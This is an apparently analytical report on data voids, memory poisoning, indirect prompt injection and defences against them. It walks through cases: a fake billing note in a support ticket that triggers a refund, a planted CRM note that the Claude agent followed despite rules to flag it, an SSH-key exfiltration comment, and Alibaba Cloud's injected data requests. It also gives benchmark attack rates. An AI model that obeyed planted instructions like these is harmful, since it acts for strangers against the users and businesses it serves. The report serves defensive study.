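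The think tank Demos studied how five models handled claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which was founded by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and is under EU sanctions. According to a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the group's claims, 31% used its narratives without mentioning where they came from, and 52% directly refuted them.

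| Audit | Basis of the questions | Answers | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Ten chatbots tested | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, both broad and narrow | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned group | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated it; 20–34% presented it as true |
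| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% aligned with it |

Greene and Shapiro attribute the higher rates in earlier work mainly to small samples. Sample size can't be the whole reason, because GDI deliberately chose questions that lacked good sources. People who ask about the war in general are unlikely to get propaganda in reply, but the risk is much higher for those who ask about an obscure claim they have just seen online. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask about such claims. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies publish aggregate data on chatbot use, which would help answer that question.

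### Poisoned memories

A false search result affects one answer, unless the system saves it in its memory. When a new conversation begins, the software retrieves the saved notes that seem relevant. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory, describes this step as

context for session t = retrieve(memory after session t − 1, the user's new request)

Suppose an agent reads a planted page in session 3. The page becomes part of the session's record, and the software may save some of that record as a note. When the software retrieves the note in session 10, the page is no longer in the model's context, and the note may not show that its content came from a stranger. If the agent acts on the note and saves the result, the error can compound.

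Researchers began with attacks on the stored records. AgentPoison, listed in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), poisons an agent's memory or knowledge base. Later work looked at how an outsider could get a poisoned record saved. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) discusses Zombie Agents, an attack in which an agent picks up poisoned text from malicious web pages. Against retrieval-based memory, the attack needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so simple deduplication would stop it.

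Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested a more practical version on recent models. Their attacker controls a document, web page or code repository and uses it to make the assistant save an invented fact about the user. The antivirus vendor might try to plant a note that the user's company has standardized on its program. The false memory then does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant. The chance of success has three parts:

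P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved later) × P(acted on)

GPT-5.5 saved the poisoned memories up to 99.8% of the time, and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Once the system had retrieved a poisoned memory, the models took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations. How often the system retrieves the memory depends on what the user asks next. If it did so in half of later conversations, the attack would succeed in about 30% to 44% of them at GPT-5.5's highest save rate. A saved memory lasts, so the attacker gets another chance with each new conversation.

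### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Businesses have already tried this as marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt tells the assistant to summarize the page but also to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days of checking links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Some used ready-made tools marketed as a way to build a presence in "AI memory".

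Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants saved the notes or changed their recommendations. It says the effect varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported in its own product, Copilot. The sample came from email, so it doesn't show how common the buttons are on the web.

An assistant can refuse to save anything that a web page tells it to save, but this method gets around that defense. When the user clicks the link, the instruction arrives in the user's own message, and the assistant has good reason to obey its user. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* likewise finds that existing prompt injection defenses only partly cover memory poisoning.

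### Checking where a document comes from

A system can judge retrieved content by the reputation of its source, preferring established outlets or excluding sites with a bad record. This would probably have prevented the rabies answer, since no reputable outlet had reported the death of a president.

GDI had proposed exclusion lists as a possible solution, and it tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. The list cut the number of answers that drew on search results from those sites from 30 of 34 to one. Yet it did not reduce the number of answers that agreed with the false claims, which was 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the result suggests that blocking known sites isn't enough when other sites carry the same story.

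Lists also go out of date as new sites appear. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* notes that the Pravda network keeps adding domains. False claims can also gain credibility by appearing on a more reputable site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network among Wikipedia's sources and in X's Community Notes, which are meant to correct misleading posts. Microsoft warns that a site with a trustworthy front page may have comments and forums that nobody checks. A reputation score for the whole site would apply to both the antivirus vendor's comment and the article above it.

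A company can be much stricter with its own document store, where it can decide who may add or edit a text and keep a log of every change. Access control stops a stranger from planting five texts, and the log makes them easier to remove if someone does plant them. Access control doesn't stop an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, or an employee with permission to write, whom Zou and colleagues include among their attackers. It also does little if the store automatically takes in customer emails, supplier documents or copies of web pages. Such material needs a label that keeps it separate from what the company's staff wrote.

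### Agreement, similarity and dates

A system can also check whether several sources agree. With five retrieved passages and a simple majority vote, an attacker needs to control three of them. Phan and colleagues mention two defenses, RobustRAG and Astute RAG, that isolate or consolidate retrieved passages before the model answers. Both need extra model calls for every question, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

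The vote protects well-covered topics. If only one genuine page exists, two planted passages outvote it, and if none exists, a single planted passage decides the answer. Repetition makes this worse. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread across so many fringe outlets that AI systems summarizing them reinforce it. A system should count ten sites that copy one press release as one source. Claude did roughly this in the Volnoye answer, when it noted that all the reports it had found came from state media citing the same ministry. But tracing a claim to its origin is difficult when the copies don't name their source, and an attacker can easily leave it out.

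Planted passages for the same question tend to be similar because they share a purpose. RAGDefender, a filter that Phan and colleagues used for comparison, groups retrieved passages by the similarity of their embeddings and flags those that look like an attack. But good passages resemble one another too. Many newspapers print the same agency report almost word for word, and pages about a narrow technical question use the same terms. An attacker can also have a language model write each passage in a different style.

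Phan and colleagues' own filter treats similarity as a good sign. It is built to remove hidden instructions, which usually have little to do with the question, so it keeps passages that are relevant and close to one another. It measures relevance as

relevance = −½ log(1 − similarity²)

where the similarity is that between the question and the group of passages it keeps. A similarity of 0.6 gives a relevance of 0.22, and 0.9 gives 0.83. Five passages written to match a question and support the same false answer would probably score very well. A developer who installs such a filter against prompt injection could therefore make false content slightly more likely to reach the model. On a topic with few sources, a clustering filter has the opposite weakness: if four of five passages are planted, the honest one is the outlier.

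Dates can sometimes help expose false content. A page that appeared last week and contradicts years of stable coverage is suspect, and so is a report of an important event that nobody else has covered after several days. DuckDuckGo's false answer was still appearing in late June, more than two weeks after the supposed death on June 7, when a real death would have been reported worldwide. This reasoning doesn't work for the capture of a small village, which might get little coverage even if it happened. It is also unreliable in the first hours after any real event, when few honest reports exist. An author can also put a false date on a page, just as the Miasma attackers dated their change to 2020. The date when a crawler first saw the page is harder to fake, but it can't expose a false page that the attacker put up years in advance.

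For topics with few sources, a more cautious answer may be the best available response. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show a warning when a query falls into a data void, and pass the warning to chatbots that use them. A chatbot could then tell the user that only one side has made the claim, or that it found too little to answer. This would make chatbots somewhat less useful, because many true facts also appear on only one page.

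### Reviewing and expiring memories

Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories, delete entries they don't recognize and clear the memory from time to time. The review works best on crude entries, such as a paragraph of sales copy. A short false note that the user prefers a certain supplier looks much like a real one, and few people remember everything they have told an assistant. Microsoft also suggests that security teams search links to AI assistants for words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That would catch the prompts Microsoft found, but a marketer could word the same request differently.

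Setting memories to expire doesn't require judging which are false. If every note is deleted after 30 days unless the user confirms it, a planted note has less time to do damage. But the user also loses genuine notes they haven't confirmed, and the attack can succeed on the first day. A page that the user visits regularly could also plant the note again each month.

Limiting what an assistant saves would help more, but the assistant would do worse at long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* finds that saving and retrieving notes freely makes agents better at such tasks and also easier to poison. A developer could have the assistant record where each note came from and ask the user before saving anything based on outside content. Pulipaka and colleagues' attack starts from such content, so a careful user would have a chance to stop it. The record would be less useful against the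 "Summarize with AI" buttons, because it would list the user as the source.

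## Instructions hidden in what the model reads

An attacker who can plant a false claim on a web page can also plant instructions there for any AI agent that reads it, a technique called indirect prompt injection. In a large test of agents that run commands, published in October 2026, such instructions worked in about one run in five when the agents had no added defenses. Developers report that the attacks succeed in about 3% of attempts or less against several newer models. An attacker can often try again, but this raises the odds of success by less than the simplest calculation predicts. There is far more evidence that people try these attacks than that the attacks have harmed anyone.

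### Why a model may obey a stranger's sentence

Because the system prompt, the user's request and any retrieved text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, all of them affect the probability it computes for the next token:

P(next token | system prompt, user's request, retrieved text)

Models learn to give less authority to text marked as tool output, but this is only a tendency, and no separate component checks which sentence led to which output. If an email contains a sentence that makes the model most likely to continue with a command to forward the inbox, the model will probably write that command.

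Developers can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction in retrieved text, because agents need to follow some of them. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to install a library. The library's README file lists two other packages to install first, and the agent has to follow those steps to do its job. If an attacker adds a third step that uploads a password file, it appears in the same file, behind the same marker and in the same style. The model has to work out from the meaning of the steps which ones serve the programmer's purpose.

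For this reason, the comparison with SQL injection holds only in part. A parameterised query works because a database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, whereas an agent has to interpret an email to answer it. Even if a model received instructions and data through separate channels, it would still have to act on some of the data. SQL also has a fixed grammar, so software can tell whether a string contains a command, but an English statement with no command in it, such as a claim that a manager has approved a payment, can still cause an agent to make the payment.

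Repairs are also harder to confirm. A programmer who fixes an SQL flaw can repeat the attack and see it fail. With a language model, the same injected sentence may fail 30 times and work on the 31st, because the software usually picks each token partly at random.

### A support ticket that asks for a refund

An online shop might have an AI agent that can read support tickets, look up orders and issue refunds. A customer receives a lamp with a loose switch and writes a ticket. Most of it is an honest complaint, but the last sentence imitates an internal note from the shop's billing team and asks for an immediate refund.

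Placing the text takes no skill, since anyone can submit the shop's form. The ticket is short, polite and on topic, and it contains a real order number, so a check for garbled text or unusual words would not flag it.

The next morning, an employee asks the agent to summarize the new tickets. The software fetches 30 of them and adds them to the model's input after a tool marker. The customer's sentence is certain to reach the model because the agent reads every ticket, whereas the antivirus vendor's fake comparison test had to outrank other pages first.

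Customers may ask for refunds, and a good summary will mention that this one did. But the employee asked only for a summary, and a customer has no authority to approve a payment. If the model treats the sentence as a customer's request, it writes that the customer reports a loose switch and would like a refund. It may instead write a call to the refund tool if it treats the sentence as a real note from the billing team.

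The software then receives a correctly written refund command and runs it. The command would look the same if the employee had asked for the refund, so the software can't detect that the request came from a customer. The shop loses the price of a lamp. If the agent had no refund tool, the same misreading would have caused, at worst, an inaccurate summary.

The security company Reco got a similar result in a test of Claude Fable 5 running Salesforce's customer-management agent. Reco planted a fake internal routing note in a potential customer's record. Although the system prompt included instructions to treat such fields as passive data and flag any instructions in them, the model followed the note and searched for another company's deals. Its stated reason was to avoid interfering with an existing deal. The search alone did little damage, but the agent was about to draft a follow-up message,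 which could have carried the results outside the company. Reco describes one success, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

### Direct injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 defines it as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions. For example, a user might try to talk the shop's chatbot into a larger discount than its system prompt allows. This is easier for the model to judge than the ticket, because the text comes from a known role and openly conflicts with a rule from a higher-priority role.

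A jailbreak targets the model's safety rules, which come from its training. Refusal is a learned tendency that depends on the model recognizing a request as harmful. Many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look unlike the ones the model learned to refuse, for example by presenting it as fiction or spreading it over several messages.

Training a model to refuse more readily also makes it turn down more reasonable requests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones.

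### A test with 19 models

Many early tests of indirect injection were artificial. One pasted malicious text straight into prompts, and another simulated a single tool call. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out whole tasks in isolated copies of a working computer. The 40 tasks included fixing bugs, organizing files and deploying software. The agents typed one command at a time, and the team hid instructions where the agents would naturally look, such as in files, file names, settings and program output.

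The team wrote 56 attack scenarios, covering data theft, tampering with data, gaining extra privileges, weakening a system's protections and tampering with the software it installs. In one example, a comment in a script contained an instruction to upload the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines. The team ran each attack once on each task that had a suitable place for it, for a total of 41,824 attacked runs across 19 models. The success rates below come from the 26,220 runs that had no added defenses.

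Nguyen and colleagues scored each run in two ways. GPT-4o-mini read the record and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Noticing or quoting the instruction didn't count. Separately, a program looked for concrete traces, such as stolen files or changed credentials. Averaged over the models, the judge found a successful attack in 19.6% of runs and the program in 15.4%. These are some of the results:

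| Model | Attack success (judge) | Attack success (traces) | Own task done, no attack | Own task done, under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 92.5% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.9% | 16.2% | 17.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
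| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 62.5% | 42.5% |

Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% is misleading, because a spending limit cut its runs short. The ranking also depends on the measure. GPT-5.4 did better than average according to the judge but worse according to the program. People who checked a sample of runs agreed only moderately with GPT-4o-mini, which tended to miss successful attacks, so the true average may be higher than 19.6%.

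### Capability and robustness

More capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 followed hidden instructions about three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a legitimate step and carried it out along with the user's task. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the result would usually have had no reason to suspect an attack.

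Across models, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. Higher-scoring models were slightly harder to attack, but a correlation this weak could easily be chance with so few models. Larger models were not consistently safer. The larger of two Llama models was safer than the smaller one, and so was the larger of two Gemma models, but the larger of two Qwen2.5 models was more vulnerable.

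A more capable model may recognize a suspicious instruction more easily but also carry it out more reliably. For Llama 3.2 3B, the judge counted nearly twice as many successful attacks as the program did, which suggests that this weak model often attempted the instructions but failed to complete them. For GPT-5, the two rates were almost equal.

Models that took more steps on normal tasks also tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50. But the team found no such relationship among the runs of any one model, so extra steps probably don't directly cause the vulnerability by giving an injection more chances.

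Every model refused outright in at most 1.0% of runs, and failed attacks were hardly ever the result of a refusal. Haiku 4.5 resisted most attacks but finished far fewer of its tasks when under attack, and a failed deployment can also harm the user.

### The software around the model

The agents in these runs used a simple program that gave them little more than a command line. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had succeeded and repeated them with the same model, task and attack in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding tools. The attack succeeded again in 102 cases, or 22.4%. The rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5 Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code.

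This doesn't mean that the two tools stop 78% of attacks, because the team tested only attacks that had already succeeded once. Models behave partly at random, so some of these attacks would have failed on a second run in the original program too. Others that failed at first, and so were left out, might have worked in the two tools. Even so, the drop is large enough that the 19.6% average is a poor guide to the risk in a commercial product.

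The test also used slightly older models. It included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but none of the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. Nguyen and colleagues cite a public competition from earlier in 2026, reported by Dziemian and colleagues, that tested leading models with defenses already in place. Participants found more than 8,000 successful attacks across 41 scenarios, and at least some worked on each of the 13 models. When many people try, finding at least one attack that works on a model is much easier than making a given attack work reliably.

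### Developers' own figures

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that come with new models. The figures below come from 2026:

| Model | Test | Counted over | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Computer use, no added safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
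| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 attempts | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Single attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Single attempts | 2.87% |

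In the Opus 4.6 figures reported by the news site VentureBeat, the attack's success depended heavily on the setting. It never worked in a restricted coding environment, but it worked on about one attempt in six when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Safeguards outside the model helped, but attackers still got through within 200 attempts in more than half of the cases.

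ThreatCluster's *Claude Opus 5 Achieves 2% Success Rate Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* gives figures for Opus 5 and its predecessor on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside testing company. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's models seem to be getting more resistant to injection, at least on the tests it reports.

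OpenAI attacks its own models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find successful injections. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models already scored too well on the usual robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives GPT-6 Sol's robustness as 99.99% for direct attacks and 97.13% for indirect ones. If the two sets of tests are comparable, direct failures fell by about four-fifths between the models and indirect failures by about a quarter. That would fit the idea that models learn to resolve conflicts between known roles more easily than they learn to judge which parts of a document to follow.

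Opus 5's 2% and GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% aren't directly comparable, because the first counts cases in which any of 15 attempts worked and the second counts single attempts. OpenAI's attacks may also be much stronger than Gray Swan's, so even converting one figure into the other wouldn't settle which model is safer. TechRepublic also points out that OpenAI's percentages describe its own test environments, not the chance that a real system will be breached.

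Comparing results across one company's reports can also mislead. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June system card, gives the success rate of injection attacks in coding as 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.6 had been 0%. Opus 4.8 may be more vulnerable than Opus 4.6, but the attacks may also have improved. The June test used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's behavior.

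Both companies have since released newer models than the ones the figures above describe. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates from November 9 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) from November 17.

### What repeated attempts add

The customer with the lamp could send another ticket tomorrow. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

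P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% per attempt, the formula gives a 35% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and a 77% chance in 50. An attacker who keeps trying could therefore have a high chance of success even when the rate per attempt is low.

Measured rates are lower than this formula predicts. Claude Opus 5's reported rate for one attempt is 0.2%, so the formula predicts 3.0% over 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. Rounding could explain most of that difference, because a true rate of 0.15% would also round to 0.2% and would give a prediction of 2.2%. Rounding can't explain the difference for Opus 4.6 on computer use. Its rate for one attempt is 17.8%, so the formula predicts 78.6% after about eight attempts and near certainty after 200, but the measured rate after 200 attempts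 was 78.6%.

The formula fails because attempts on the same case are not independent. As with Hu and colleagues' backdoored agents, some cases are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, perhaps because the harmful action looks obviously wrong in that setting. If an attack has failed 50 times on the same case, that case is probably one of the hard ones, and the 51st attempt is less likely to work than average.

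With a separate success rate pᵢ for each case, the expected share of cases that an attacker breaks within k attempts is

average over cases of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

This can never exceed what the simple formula gives for the average rate, and it is lower whenever the cases differ and k is more than 1. A simple mixture of cases reproduces both of Opus 4.6's figures. Suppose the attack never works in 21.4% of cases and works on 22.6% of attempts in the rest. The average for one attempt is then 0.786 × 22.6% = 17.8%, and 200 attempts break practically all of the vulnerable cases, or 78.6% of the total. The real cases surely vary more than this, but differences between cases can account for the gap.

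The number of cases may also have been small. A test with 14 scenarios would give 78.6% if attacks succeeded in 11 of them and 57.1% if they succeeded in eight. If so, the apparent benefit of the safeguards comes from only three scenarios, and another set might have given quite different results.

An attacker may instead learn from each failure and do better on later attempts than on the first, in which case the simple formula would give too low a figure. Adaptive tests are meant to capture this, though an automated attacker with a fixed budget may still stop sooner than a determined person.

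An attack that scores 0% in a test may still sometimes succeed. If 200 independent attempts on one case all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because an attack with that rate would fail 200 times in a row about 5% of the time. Reusing the same attack 200 times would be even weaker evidence that different attacks fail.

Many attackers don't need to break into any particular system. Someone who sends one message to 10,000 agents, each with a 0.2% chance of obeying, can expect about 20 successes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The success rate for a single attempt is the most useful figure for mass attacks like this, but a company worried about a targeted attack should look at the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

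### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to agents

In a real case that came to light in December 2026, the instructions came from a large company's own service. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer was using an AI agent to run ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some queries began to return a 7,153-byte block of English text instead of the normal answer. The text instructed the agent to send back details about the computer and its user, including the login name, public internet address and location of the project's code. It also requested the agent's task, operating instructions and available tools.

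The queries needed none of this information. The developer repeated them with a separate program and confirmed that the responses carried a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. These responses appeared only when a request included the exact text that identifies the official tool. The checks suggest that the responses came from the company's service rather than a tampered copy of the tool, although they were run on one person's machine and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behavior.

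Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts. It said a high rate of requests had triggered them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and it promised to stop returning such information as prompts. This explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, in which a single request with the right identifier was enough to trigger the prompts, but his earlier hour of heavy use may have left his account or connection under suspicion.

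Checking where the text came from would not have helped here, because the agent had contacted the right company through its official tool over a secure connection. The response still contained instructions that served the company rather than the user. The format made the instructions more convincing, since software often has to supply extra details after a failed request.

### Attempts and harm

The Alibaba Cloud case is good evidence that a company used prompt injection on its own customers' agents, but it isn't evidence of stolen data. The developer never supplied the information, The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had supplied it, and the company hasn't said whether it received any.

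Other real cases have similar gaps. Microsoft's count of "Summarize with AI" prompts measured attempts. The Miasma worm did steal credentials, but only its Cursor file relied on prompt injection.

Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that would have let an attacker extract data through a hidden instruction without the user doing anything. This was a serious weakness in a real product, but demonstrating it doesn't establish that criminals used it. The 8,000 successful attacks in the public competition aren't evidence of criminal use either, because participants were invited to make them.

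The small number of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that the attacks are harmless. In the shop example, the records would show a normal refund issued by an authorized agent, and the employee would have a good summary of the morning's tickets. To recognize the attack, someone would have to compare the refund with what the employee had asked for, then find the instruction hidden in the ticket. That requires a log of what the agent read as well as what it did.

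## Defences against prompt injection

Developers have four main ways to protect an agent from instructions hidden in what it reads. They can screen or clean the text, mark which parts are untrusted, train the model to ignore instructions in those parts, or limit what the agent can do if it obeys one anyway. The best training methods now stop most attacks with little loss of usefulness. Strict limits can rule out some attacks entirely, but in one test agents under such limits could finish only 13% of their ordinary tasks.

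### The same sentence in two tasks

Screening input for injections is an unusually difficult data quality check, because whether a sentence in an email is an attack depends on what the user asked the agent to do. A filter for training data, by contrast, can reject a garbled page regardless of who will use it.

Suppose an agent reads an email in which a colleague says that an automatic reply confirming receipt is fine. The agent should reply if the user asked it to confirm receipt of new contracts. If the user asked only for a summary, the agent has no permission to send anything, and replying would let the sender decide what the agent does.

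In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in a single clause. In one email the clause claims authority, for example by saying that company policy already allows the assistant to reply, and in the other it makes an ordinary request. They ran two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, on the emails alone. The older version scored a random email claiming authority higher than a random ordinary one 43% of the time, and the newer version did so 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

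The test is difficult for detectors because the emails contain none of the usual attack phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. But a detector that reads only the email also lacks the information it needs to recognise an attack. Giving it the user's request as well would help with the contracts example, but not with every case. For example, an email might say that the department head has approved a travel refund. The agent should act on this claim only if it is true, but the wording is the same either way.

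### Screening and cleaning

A typical detector is a small classifier that scores each document or tool result. If the score is above a threshold, the software discards the text before the agent reads it. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, compared several detectors and other defenses on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. He used 180 attacked cases from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with one attempt at each:

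| Defense | Attack success | Ordinary tasks done, relative to no defense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| PromptGuard-2 (detector) | 20.5% | 100% |
| DeBERTa (detector) | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 1.1% | 58.2% |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.6% | 88.2% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| Removing tools the task seems not to need | 0.0% | 10.9% |

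The detectors that caught the most attacks also blocked much of the agent's normal work. The last column covers only tasks with no attack, where PromptGuard-2 appeared not to block the agent's work. When an attack was present, the agent completed 31% of tasks with PromptGuard-2 and 55% with no defense. Discarding a poisoned email also discards the information the user needed from it. In the shop example from the previous section, the employee's summary would omit the customer's complaint about the lamp.

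How much a defence disrupts ordinary tasks also depends on the setup. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested PIGuard on AgentDojo, but with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model. PIGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 33.3% to 3.3% without causing any ordinary tasks to fail. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms on their own traffic rather than rely on someone else's figure.

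Cleaning aims to remove only the harmful part of a document. The simplest version strips text that readers can't see, such as white letters on a white background. That would stop the CV with a hidden message, but not the fake billing note in the support ticket, which is in plain view. It can also remove useful invisible text, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

MINE, the filter that Phan and colleagues published in November 2026, cleans text by keeping relevant passages rather than by recognizing attacks. It first splits the retrieved text into sentences and joins short ones until each piece has at least 50 characters. It then looks for the group of pieces with the highest value of

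score = relevance to the question − 0.4 × spread

The spread is the average squared distance of the pieces' embeddings from the center of the group. A document with 40 pieces has about a trillion possible groups, so MINE doesn't try them all. It starts with equal weights for every piece, adjusts them in 20 small steps that raise the score, and keeps the five pieces with the most weight for a short text or the top 40 for a long one. The model receives these in order of weight, with an instruction to answer only from them.

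In a test with 694 questions and five kinds of fixed attack, Llama-3.1-70B followed 70.5% of the injections with no defense and answered 39.4% of the questions correctly. With MINE, it followed 0.55% of the injections and answered 91.9% of the questions correctly. The attack success rate was 7.6% when the defense kept the five pieces closest to the question without considering how they fit together. When there was no attack, MINE lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92.5% to 92.2%.

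Defences generally protect less well against attacks adapted to them than against fixed attacks. For MINE, adapting the attacks raised their success rate to 4.8% on short texts and 23.2% on long ones.

MINE is best suited to questions whose answer is in a few sentences. An employee who asks for a summary of 30 tickets needs information from every ticket, and a fake note about a refund is relevant to that request. The splitting step also assumes normal prose, so it can fail to separate an injection from the code or table around it. In a test of agents' tool calls, MINE cut attack success for the same Llama model from 96.5% to 2.1%, but the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 98.8% to 90.2%.

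### Marking untrusted text

Marking leaves the text in place and shows the model where it came from. Spotlighting puts delimiters around each tool result. The "sandwich" method repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

Delimiters lowered the attack success rate by only about an eighth in both Russinovich's test and that of He and colleagues. Repeating the request lowered it by about a third in Russinovich's test and about half in the other. Both methods use few resources, but like role markers, they work only if the model follows them. When an attack imitated the markers that separate turns in a chat, Spotlighting made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B. The attack succeeded 45.7% of the time with Spotlighting and 46.2% without it.

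CounterSteer puts the mark inside the model. Russinovich ran a model on pairs of cases that differed in whether it followed an embedded instruction, and took the average difference in its internal activity. This gives a direction d that roughly represents treating text as an instruction. In use, the software changes the activity h at every token of tool output to

h − α × σ × d

and then rescales the result to its original length. Here σ is the normal variation along that direction and α sets the strength of the change. The software doesn't have to decide which sentences are suspicious, because it already knows which tokens came from a tool and treats them all alike.

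In the main tests of five open models, this method lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, and the models still completed at least 93% as many ordinary tasks as without it. It worked much less well when the attacker wanted the agent to make a legitimate tool call with one value changed, such as the recipient of a message. When the attacker could try 24 wordings per case, these attacks succeeded in 13 of 18 cases. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model can't add it.

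### Training the model to ignore injections

Developers can fine-tune a model on examples that pair injected text with a good answer, which completes the user's task, and a bad one, which follows the attacker's instructions. Meta-SecAlign, an earlier method, does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one while keeping the model close to the original.

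Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, published in October, argue that staying close to the original is a mistake here, because the original obeys injections. Both methods minimize

loss = −log σ(β × (new preference − reference preference))

A preference is the log probability of the good answer minus that of the bad one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1 in these experiments. The new preference comes from the model in training, given the attacked input. The reference preference comes from the original model, given the attacked input in DPO and the same input without the injection in SecPO.

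Suppose the original model favors the bad answer by 10 with the injection and the good answer by 50 without it. A partly trained model favors the good answer by 10 under attack. Its DPO loss is only 0.13, because it already favors the good answer much more than the original does under attack, so further training changes it little. Its SecPO loss is 4.02, so training keeps pushing it toward the original's behavior without an attack.

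The team also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, another language model wrote up to 240 injections, and the developers trained on the most effective one. This took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 processors for an 8-billion-parameter model. They then reused the saved injections to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, which took seven hours on eight processors:

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Attempts per case | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
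| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 1 | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
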